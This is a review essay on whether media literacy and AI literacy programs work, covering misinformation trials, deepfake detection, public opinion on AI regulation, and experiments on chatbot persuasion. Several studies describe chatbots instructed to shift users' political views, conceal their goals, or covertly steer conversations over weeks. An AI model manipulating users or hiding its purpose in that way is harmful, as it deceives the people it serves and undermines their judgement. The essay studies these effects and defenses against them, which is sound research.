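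Text-message courses have worked surprisingly well. Researchers in Kenya recruited about 9,000 people through Facebook advertisements and sent them one message a day for five days about misleading reasoning, emotional manipulation or both. All three courses improved discernment, and the gains were still present seven to 11 weeks later. The course on emotional manipulation worked best. Democratic Erosion found that, of four programs measured both early and late, only the Kenyan one produced a lasting benefit. The US Department of Labor's AI course uses nearly the same format, so the Kenyan result is encouraging for it, though participants in Kenya received a small payment for taking part.

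A Hungarian trial, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, tested another way to make a lesson last, by casting participants as the family's expert on misinformation. After four weeks, discernment was higher by d = 0.21 and belief in real political news had not changed. The evidence for less belief in fake news was fairly strong, but the evidence for better discernment was weaker because a Bayesian analysis of the same data favored no effect by about four to one.

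### Better judgement or blanket distrust

A media literacy lesson can lower belief in false headlines by teaching people to tell true from false or by making them doubt everything. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* describes the second effect in research on lie detection. People tend to assume messages are true, so they are good at recognizing true ones and bad at recognizing false ones. When researchers made them suspicious, they caught more lies but also rejected more truths.

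A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose people believe 80 percent of true headlines and 50 percent of false ones before a lesson. Their discernment is the gap between the two, 30 percentage points. The table compares three possible lessons. The last column shows how many of 100 headlines people would judge correctly if 90 were true and 10 were false.

| | Believe true headlines | Believe false headlines | Discernment | Correct out of 100 |
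|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 77 |
| After a lesson in judgement | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 79 |
| After a lesson in distrust | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 61 |
| After a lesson with some of each | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 71 |

The lessons in judgement and distrust would get the same score if a researcher measured only belief in false headlines. Measuring discernment reveals the weakness of the distrust lesson. But higher discernment doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. The last lesson raises discernment by 20 points, yet people make more mistakes than before, because most of what they read is true and they now doubt more of it.

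Some mistakes do more harm than others. Believing that exorcism can cure snake bites, as 55 percent of students in the control villages in Bihar did, can be fatal, while wrongly doubting a football result does very little harm.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook-style posts that contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these interventions lowered belief in true claims. In Hong Kong, none had a significant effect. Hoes and colleagues argue that because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, a small rise in general doubt could do more harm than a fall in false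 beliefs does good.

Their evidence against media literacy is weaker than the headline finding suggests. They tested standard tips on how to spot fake news and their own alternative tips on how to spot political bias. The standard tips did not significantly raise scepticism in either country, and they reduced belief in false claims in the United States. The political bias tips did raise scepticism. Neither set improved discernment. All the effects in the United States, good and bad, had disappeared a week later, which is about what one would expect from two posts.

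Other findings are mixed. In Droog and colleagues' review, ten interventions made people worse at judging true information and two made them better. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that tips made American adults doubt accurate as well as inaccurate cancer news. The most worrying result comes from a Ukrainian experiment with 412 people, described in *The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation* (Anstead, Edwards and colleagues, 2025). People who had training were more sceptical of both true and false news up to a year later.

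In Bihar, the course made students slightly more doubtful of true stories at first. Four months later that effect was no longer detectable, but the course still helped students judge false stories. Amar and colleagues also defend a little extra doubt where people believe nearly everything, and mention Indian news outlets that showed video game footage as real combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan. That defense is reasonable in rural Bihar but harder to make in a country where many people already distrust reliable news.

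Long courses seem less likely than brief warnings to cause blanket distrust, though the Ukrainian result shows that training can cause it too. It probably matters whether a lesson includes practice with true stories as well as false ones.

### From a classroom to a population

A good course can have little effect on a country if it reaches few people or its effect fades. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people the course reaches, multiplied by its effect on them, multiplied by the share of the effect that remains. Anstead and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 11 countries in which only 9 percent of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received training in using online tools against misinformation. More encouragingly, 58 percent were interested in it.

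The illustrative calculation below uses the 9 percent, the effects from the Indian trials and approximate rates of decay. The other values are guesses.

| Scenario | Reach | Effect at first | Share remaining | Average effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long course, current European reach | 9% | 0.32 | 80% | 0.02 |
| Short tips shown to most people | 60% | 0.11 | 40% | 0.03 |
| Long course for half the population | 50% | 0.32 | 80% | 0.13 |

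At current reach, the best course in the literature shifts the population average by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect. Short tips have about the same average effect because they reach many more people. This explains some of the disagreement over light and intensive programs, since a government that cannot pay for wide reach gets about the same average effect from either. The long course has a larger average effect only if a country makes it routine, for example by adding it to the school curriculum.

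Some of these numbers could be too pessimistic. If each student passed the benefit on to one parent, as in Bihar, the effect of the long course at current reach would almost double. An average over everyone may also be the wrong measure if the people who take the course are unusually influential, such as teachers or local journalists.

In Bihar, however, the effect fell from 0.32 to 0.26 over about four months, a difference small enough to be chance. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, about half would remain after a year and less than a tenth after four years, a common interval between elections. In that case, it would make little sense to teach the skill once at school and expect adults to still have it when they vote, unless they also got refresher lessons.

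### What carries over to AI oversight

The Bihar students applied what they had learned about health rumors to political ones, so a course on AI might likewise help people question a company's claims about its products. But citizens can't check a developer's account of its own tests as easily as a student can check a story about cow urine with a health worker. Separate experiments have tested whether lessons or warnings protect people from a persuasive chatbot.

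Blanket distrust would be especially harmful to AI oversight, because the public can't put pressure on anyone unless it trusts careful evaluators more than company press releases. Four months after the Bihar course, students were more distrustful of unreliable sources, by 0.14 standard deviations, but no more trusting of reliable ones.

Better judgement also did not reliably lead to action. In the Bihar trial, students could enter a lottery for a subscription, choosing either a credible newspaper or an entertainment magazine. They could also volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to help local government counter false stories in a crisis, which the researchers said would take time and effort. Across the whole sample, the course had no significant effect on these choices. Boys who had taken it were somewhat more willing to act and girls were not, although the gap between them could be chance. The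 volunteering offer was the closest any of these trials came to testing whether people who can judge a claim will act on it, but correcting rumors is very different from confronting an AI company.

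## Does AI literacy change how people judge and use AI?

Experiments on AI literacy are newer and shorter than the media literacy trials, and most measure the effects on the same day. They show that a few sentences of warning can make a chatbot less persuasive, and that half an hour of training can help people tell real photographs from AI-made ones. There is much less evidence that either benefit lasts. Some of the skills may become useless as AI systems improve.

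### A warning before a political conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans in which the researchers instructed AI models to shift people's political views. Participants rated their views before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges with a model. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's starting position, or in a randomly chosen direction if that position was near the middle of the scale.

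Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident and still be wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In the control group, which saw no warning, views moved 8.42 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale. The warnings cut that movement by 48.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 36.8 to 59.5 percent).

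Some of the control group's 8.42-point shift may not be persuasion, because people who start near one end of a scale tend to answer closer to the middle the second time. That doesn't affect the comparison between groups. But the "about half" estimate depends on the averaging method. Pooling the results in points instead of percentages gives a reduction of 2.06 points, or about a quarter of 8.42. The two estimates probably differ because the control group's shift varied a lot between issues and studies.

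In the Grok experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take. This made no detectable difference, so knowing that a model might have a motive was apparently enough.

The warning did not noticeably lower trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100, a change consistent with zero. This is encouraging because many media literacy lessons made people doubt reliable news too. But a question about general trust doesn't measure whether people got better at judging arguments. Warned participants may have resisted good arguments as well as bad ones, and most of these political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides. A better test would add a chatbot that gave accurate, balanced information and check whether warned people still learned from it.

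The biggest limitation is that participants read the warning just before the conversation, and Orchinik and Rand report no later follow-up. These experiments therefore can't show whether a spring course would protect anyone in an autumn election. If the effect fades as quickly as that of many short media literacy lessons, the warning would have to appear inside the chatbot, and delivering it would depend more on companies or regulators than on teachers.

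### What people need to know about a chatbot

The European Union already requires a different notice, with Article 50 of the AI Act obliging chatbot providers since August 2, 2026 to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that idea on 1,500 British adults, each of whom discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that had secret instructions to persuade them.

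Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, so the label made no real difference. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

The label probably failed because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Recognizing AI is one of the competences on Long and Magerko's list, but it did not protect people here. Learning about the chatbot's purpose did protect them, and it also made them more willing to support penalties against the campaign behind the chatbot.

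These experiments put every participant into a persuasive conversation, which may be rare in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Over eight weeks, attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. The covert effect was smaller because natural openings seldom came up. A warning is therefore most useful where someone seeks out a political conversation with a chatbot, or where a campaign starts one. In everyday use, there may be little persuasion to prevent, at least on a single topic.

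### Playing the part of a language model

A warning tells people that a model may mislead them, while a lesson can explain how that comes about. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which the learner plays a language model in training. It has three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The learner predicts the next word in a text.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The learner answers questions by imitating example answers.
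3. **Reinforcement learning from human feedback.** The learner chooses between two acceptable answers, and a score rewards the one that people would prefer.

The researchers randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to LLMimic or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another asked for money without any good cause, and the third steered people toward "featured" hotels. No real money changed hands, but the researchers asked participants to act as if it did.

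People who had used LLMimic had 42 percent lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted than people in the video group. The difference in the share of people who complied is smaller. For example, if half of the video group had complied, about 37 percent of the LLMimic group would have. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the study had no follow-up test.

The LLMimic tutorial made people somewhat more resistant to all three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity. Among people who did pay, LLMimic users showed hints of better judgement. On average, they gave more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). Few people paid the chatbot with no cause, so its averages are uncertain.

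It is also unclear which part of the tutorial worked. It explained how developers train models, but it also had learners write persuasive messages about losing weight and showed them how models use emotional appeals. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the persuasion lessons, which were in effect a longer version of Orchinik and Rand's warning, rather than from understanding how models work.

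### Self-rated and tested literacy

LLMimic users rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group rated theirs, but those ratings did not explain their resistance. Relying on self-ratings is a common problem in AI literacy research, where many studies ask people how much they know instead of testing them. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Lintner that found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which relied on self-ratings.

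Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, had Taiwanese teachers rate their own AI literacy and take a test of it. One self-rating item was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." A test question asked which classroom task called for a high "temperature," the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new costumes for a video game character, rather than a factual task such as listing the characters' abilities. Self-ratings and test scores were weakly correlated among the 288 teachers who completed both. Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves.

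Verí pooled three other studies, all of German-speaking adults, and found a correlation of 0.055 between self-rated and tested AI literacy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. The confidence interval, -0.047 to 0.156, includes zero. The exact figure isn't reliable, because the three studies come from one research program and the largest contains an unexplained statistical discrepancy. But in one of the same studies, scores on two objective tests correlated at 0.58, which suggests that the tests measure something real.

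Self-ratings can mislead in either direction. They can rise when people have learned little. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 605 people an interactive tutorial, a text version of it, or no tutorial. The tutorials covered topics such as fairness and bias in data. On the topic of how datasets embody a point of view, the share of correct answers rose from 53 to 67 percent with the interactive tutorial and from 46 to 58 percent with no tutorial. After adjusting for starting scores, the three groups did not differ significantly on the topic studied.

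On questions about other topics, the interactive group did better than the group without a tutorial, so the tutorials may have taught something broader. On language models, however, some scores fell in all three groups, while the interactive group's average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. Judged by self-ratings alone, the tutorial on language models would have looked like one of the researchers' best.

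Self-ratings can also miss real improvement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students managed their use of a chatbot better in a science task after a school workshop, but their self-ratings barely changed and did not predict their performance.

Asking people about their habits may work better than asking them how competent they are. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on whether people verify and reflect on what an AI tells them. People who scored higher were more accurate in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. To support claims about knowledge, though, a program needs to give its participants and a control group the same test.

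### Why people who know less are more receptive

The choice of measure matters particularly for whether AI literacy makes people want to use AI more, as most people assume it does. Tully, Longoni and Appel asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, 2025).

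Their own studies found the opposite. They wrote a 25-question quiz on where companies use AI, how it works, and how people should use and regulate it. They also had two chatbots draft a 17-question quiz based on Long and Magerko's 17 competencies. People with lower scores were generally more receptive to AI:

- Among 234 undergraduates, lower scorers were more willing to let a chatbot write their assignments.
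- Among 401 online participants, lower scorers had used AI tools more often in the previous six months. Those who described themselves as readier for new technology had also used AI more, although they tended to score higher on the quiz.
- In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, lower scorers had a stronger preference for AI over a human in tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story.

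In that last sample, each extra correct answer shifted preferences toward the human by 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, so five more correct answers would shift them by half a point. For questions about AI products in general, the link was much weaker, at 0.04 points per correct answer.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense that AI is magical. If a person believes that telling a joke takes a sense of humor, a machine that tells one seems to have a human quality, which inspires awe. Someone who knows that the machine matches patterns in its training data is less impressed. People who scored lower on AI literacy agreed more often with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical." Yet they also considered AI less capable and less ethical, and feared it more.

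The best evidence for this explanation comes from the final experiment, which randomly varied the tasks. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources.

However, Tully and colleagues measured people's AI literacy without trying to change it. People with higher quiz scores also tended to have more general knowledge. The link they found held after they controlled for this, but other differences between people could still contribute to it. A comparison of 27 countries points the same way, but its measure draws on things like job titles and online coursework, which reflect a country's AI talent more than what ordinary people know. None of these studies shows that teaching someone about AI will make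 them use it less.

This remains a reasonable worry for governments that want both more adoption and more caution, as Canada's seems to. The reversal suggests that the two goals conflict mainly where people use AI because it seems human. A good course might lead someone to rely on a chatbot less for emotional advice and more for sorting data. Answers to an optional question in the LLMimic study fit this, though the differences were small. LLMimic users were more likely than the video group to name generating content as a good use of AI (53.3 versus 49.5 percent) and less likely to name finding information (44.4 versus 50.5 percent).

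A program that counts only total use could mistake such a change for failure. It would learn more by asking which tasks people now give to AI and whether they check the results. A company that sells AI companions has a commercial reason not to explain how they work, which matters when companies pay for the teaching.

### Spotting AI-made images, audio and text

People can practise recognizing fakes more directly than any other part of AI literacy. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the flaws in AI-made images, such as misshapen hands, garbled lettering and impossible shadows. The analysts' accuracy, initially 72 percent, rose by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from analysts mistaking fewer real photographs for fakes.

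Training people to spot AI-made images can make them worse at recognizing real ones. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training improved people's detection of AI-made faces by nearly 20 points but made them 5 points worse at recognizing real faces. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans, including illustrated tips, a game and an explanation of how image generators work. The best lesson improved detection by up to 13 points without reducing trust in real images. Showing people the flaws in AI-made images worked better than explaining how the generators work.

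Such lessons depend on flaws that developers are trying to remove. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed people silent five-second clips of a person speaking, made by seven recent video generators. Viewers caught 52.6 percent of the fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent in two other deepfake collections. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that reviewers caught 68.6 percent of crisis videos from open-source generators but 52.9 percent of those from closed-source ones. Still images are sometimes easier to spot. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), young adults caught about 85 percent of portraits from two 2025-era generators. But in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult pictures, and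 participants were 54 percent accurate and improved little over repeated attempts.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online listening game with 1,768 people. The table compares four of these studies. Its last column gives discernment, the first rate minus the second, so random guessing would score zero.

| Material | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Difference |
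|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, two 2025-era generators | 84.7% | 14.3% | 70 points |
| Videos of crisis events | 60.3% | 22.8% | 38 points |
| Recorded speech | 71.2% | 35.9% | 35 points |
| Five-second clips of a person speaking | 52.6% | 24.0% | 29 points |

Shykula and colleagues call 52.6 percent "near chance," but their participants called only 24 percent of real clips fake. They could therefore tell real clips from fake ones, though not nearly well enough to rely on a single judgement.

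In the listening game, people caught about as many fakes as players of an earlier version in 2021, but they recognized only 64.1 percent of real recordings, down from 72.7 percent. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of genuine speech, though some of the drop may come from the new game's use of some newer collections of recordings. Practice helped a little, raising scores from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent after more than 15, but improvement stopped after about 20 rounds. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) likewise concludes that short training on what to listen for brings modest gains.

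There is less evidence on text. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large study in several countries in which people often did no better than chance at recognizing AI-made text, images and audio. Text also lacks visual clues such as hands or shadows, so it is unclear what a lesson would teach people to look for.

### Which abilities will last

The ability to spot flaws will probably lose its value fastest. A list of telltale signs is useful only while generators make those mistakes, and the analysts in Kamali and colleagues' experiment practised on images from the same kinds of generator they were tested on. Schools could teach the signs as a temporary aid, but the lesson would need rewriting every year, and it could leave people overconfident about fakes that lack those signs.

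Checking a claim against the world should stay useful for longer. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-made picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped the trains until inspectors had checked the bridge. This delayed 32 services, but it would have worked however good the picture was. Most people have to search online instead, which can mislead them. Kamali and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online about a false story made people more likely to believe it.

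A few sentences can teach people that a chatbot may have a hidden purpose, and that lesson will stay true however capable the models become. But people who have been warned may still be swayed more as models become more persuasive. Suppose a conversation moves an unwarned person by 8 points and a warned person by 4. If a better model were twice as persuasive and the warning still halved its effect, a warned person would move by 8 points, as much as an unwarned person does today.

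Supervising AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, is a newer skill. A user has to decide what an agent may access, notice when its plan no longer makes sense, and check its work rather than trust its report that the work is done. Verí found no validated test of whether individuals can do all of this, so it is too early to say how well people can be taught to do it. Supervision may also become harder as agents take on longer tasks that their users could not do themselves.

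Even users who have been taught well about AI cannot see the instructions a company or campaign has given its chatbot. The disclosure that halved persuasion in Britain worked because the researchers had written the instructions and chose to reveal them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that, outside a study, the accuracy of a disclosure would depend on the honesty of whoever wrote it, and they want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

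## Does knowing more about AI change what people want and whether they act?

Only a law can force companies to reveal the instructions they give their chatbots, and some supporters of AI literacy expect an informed public to demand such laws. But most survey respondents already want governments to regulate AI, including many who know little about it. Teaching people about AI could still make their support firmer or more precise, or get them to act on it.

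### What people already want

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They first asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The average answer was 5.28, and no country averaged below 4.77.

People can agree with a statement like that without giving anything up. To see what people would choose when they had to make trade-offs, the researchers ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Because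 the features varied at random, proposals aimed at safety were otherwise like those aimed at innovation, on average, so any difference in how often people chose them must come from the aim itself.

People chose the safety proposals roughly 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the others, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The gap slightly understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so choices between them don't reveal which aim people prefer. A rough calculation suggests that when the aims differed, about 60 percent chose safety.

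The preference for governments over companies was only about a quarter as large, some three points. It also varied by country, as did the preference for international rules:

| Country | Support for regulation (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, weakly | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
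| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

China's weak preference for safety could be due to chance. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were also the only countries where people did not favor international rules.

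None of the proposals concerned the development of frontier models, and someone who wants the government to write rules for police use of AI may have no view on how a company should test an unreleased model. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a more relevant survey, which asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 how important it was that a responsible body monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48 percent chose 10 and 78 percent chose 6 or higher.

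The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above." The researchers take this to mean that respondents had no opinion, but it could equally mean they distrust every option. Partnerships between countries, or between governments and companies, were the most popular of the named options.

### What Americans know about AI

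Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works. When all respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48 percent right on average, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Daily users averaged 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics.

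Yet 59 percent wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, and only 25 percent wanted minimal regulation. Other polls with milder wording have found even larger majorities. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Including the slowdown in the question makes the result more convincing, but it would mostly affect AI companies, whose leaders 74 percent of respondents trusted little or not at all.

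Americans are much less sure who should regulate AI than whether the government has done enough to regulate it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from early 2026, 65 percent said the government had done too little, and 1 percent were unsure. When asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33 percent were unsure.

In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Of those surveyed, 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33 percent chose a new federal agency, and only 21 percent chose AI companies. But independent experts can inspect a company only if it agrees or a government compels it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that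 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively.

Civic literacy could help people who want independent experts in charge. They might want to know which experts can already examine a frontier model, who pays those experts and what the experts can do about a bad result.

### Telling people about the risks

To find out what people would want if they knew more, which a poll cannot show, researchers give some people information and compare them with others who did not get it.

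*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Some critics argue that it does, and that this suits technology companies. If they are right, a lesson on catastrophic risk could weaken demand for rules against present harms.

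The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

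The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. People's rating of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. One result in May suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, because people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after the same correction, and the June experiment did not reproduce it.

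Ordinary people therefore seem able to worry about both. Critics could still be right about legislators and journalists, who have limited time and may drop one subject to take up another, because these experiments did not test that. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their article concentrates on perceived risk.

A live event can change people's views much more than headlines can. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Afterward, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject shifted less, which fits the idea that the others had learned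 something new. But the attendees chose to come, and there was no comparison group. Their median estimate of 50 percent before the event also suggests that they were an unusual audience. The survey does not show how many still held their new view a month later.

Whether worry increases demand for regulation is harder to establish. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that perceived risk and trust were moderate to strong predictors of support for slowing AI down and for banning some uses of it. In the seven-country survey, people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Both results are correlations. Someone who dislikes AI for another reason, such as a threat to their job, may both call it risky and want it banned.

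The better evidence comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment in Britain, in which people who saw a chatbot's secret instructions became more willing to support penalties against the campaign behind it. They learned what one organization had just done to them, and a general course on AI can rarely offer information that specific.

### The deficit model

Scholars of science communication use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people disagree with experts, or fail to support sensible policies, because they lack knowledge. If it were true, teaching people the facts would bring their views closer to those of experts and of one another. Many scholars in the field now reject it as a general account, and two studies show why.

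Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with Greater Science Literacy and Education Have More Polarized Beliefs on Controversial Science Topics*, used the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans, to compare beliefs on six subjects. Beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change differed by political or religious identity, and the differences were larger among people with more education and better scores on science questions. For example, well-informed conservatives and liberals were further apart on climate change than less informed ones.

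One explanation is that knowledgeable people are better at finding arguments for what their group already believes. Another is that they know better what their group believes. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations or prove that education caused the gap. Drummond and Fischhoff found little polarization on nanotechnology and genetically modified food, so knowledge doesn't divide people on every subject. It seems to do so once a subject has become part of group identity.

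Green, Aronow and colleagues (2011), in *Does Knowledge of Constitutional Principles Increase Support for Civil Liberties?*, randomly assigned 59 high school classes, with more than 1,000 students, to an enhanced civics curriculum on constitutional rights or the usual lessons. Students in the enhanced classes learned significantly more, but their support for civil liberties did not change.

This is stronger evidence than a survey because the lessons were assigned at random, and it counts against the idea that AI lessons create support for regulation. It matters less if that support already exists, because a lesson on how to file a complaint about an AI system can be useful without changing anyone's values.

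The link between knowledge of AI and preferences about it is modest and depends on the preference. Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether people could identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. About 23 percent got all three right. These people were more supportive of regulation and had a stronger preference for governments over companies, but their preference for safety over innovation was similar to everyone else's. The questions test whether people follow AI news more than whether they understand AI, so those who answered correctly may simply be more interested in politics.

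Social position made more difference to what people wanted from regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for governments over companies was 8.6 points stronger. Course designers, and many of the people who sign up for courses, probably come from the first group, so they should not assume that a better-educated public would want more caution.

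*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzed a 2023 German survey and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people considered existing policy adequate. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and argued that attitudes to AI also depend on culture, ethics and people's relationships with institutions. A patient's trust in a diagnostic system may depend partly on trust in the hospital that uses it. If so, a course explaining the system might do little to change the attitude of a patient who distrusts the hospital.

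Much depends on whether AI becomes a partisan issue, as climate change did, or avoids that, as genetically modified food has. Left-right ideology had no clear effect on preferences about regulation in the seven countries. In the United States, though, Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats between late 2024 and summer 2026, and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. The parties are still close on strict regulation, which 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans support. If they come to take opposite positions on it, Drummond and Fischhoff's results suggest that the best-informed voters would be the most divided. Programs that explain how AI oversight works may therefore do more good before such a split than after it.

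### Knowledge and participation

*What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (Delli Carpini and Keeter, 1996) makes the classic case for an informed public. It uses decades of American surveys to argue that people who know more about politics hold more stable and consistent opinions, are better at connecting their interests to their votes, and are more likely to take part. Poorer people, women and Black Americans scored lower on political knowledge on average. Ignorance therefore matters even if informing everyone would not change the average opinion, because people who understand the system get more of what they want from it.

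The best argument for civic AI literacy is that it can help people act on opinions they already hold. Two people may both think a company should have to disclose its safety tests, but only the one who knows that a state legislature is holding a hearing on the subject and accepts written comments can try to influence the outcome by submitting one.

The argument's weakness is that the direction of cause is unclear. People who enjoy politics both learn about it and take part in it, so teaching facts to someone with no interest may not lead that person to vote or write to an official. Green and colleagues' trial suggests that a relationship found in surveys may not appear in an experiment.

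Kahne and Bowyer's research suggests that the kind of teaching matters. In *Educating for Democracy in a Partisan Age* (2017), they showed 2,101 Americans aged 15 to 27 simulated online posts about political issues and asked how accurate the posts were. Political knowledge did not improve people's judgement, but those who reported having media literacy lessons did better. *Can Media Literacy Education Increase Digital Engagement in Politics?* (2019) surveyed young people over time and found that those with more opportunities at school to learn how to use digital media for public purposes were later more active in online politics, after accounting for their earlier activity.

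The young people were not randomly assigned to these lessons, and schools that offer them may differ in other ways. Still, practising an activity plausibly prepares people for it better than learning facts about it does. By that reasoning, Day of AI's advocacy plans prepare people for oversight better than the Department of Labor's lessons on prompts, even if those lessons are taught well.

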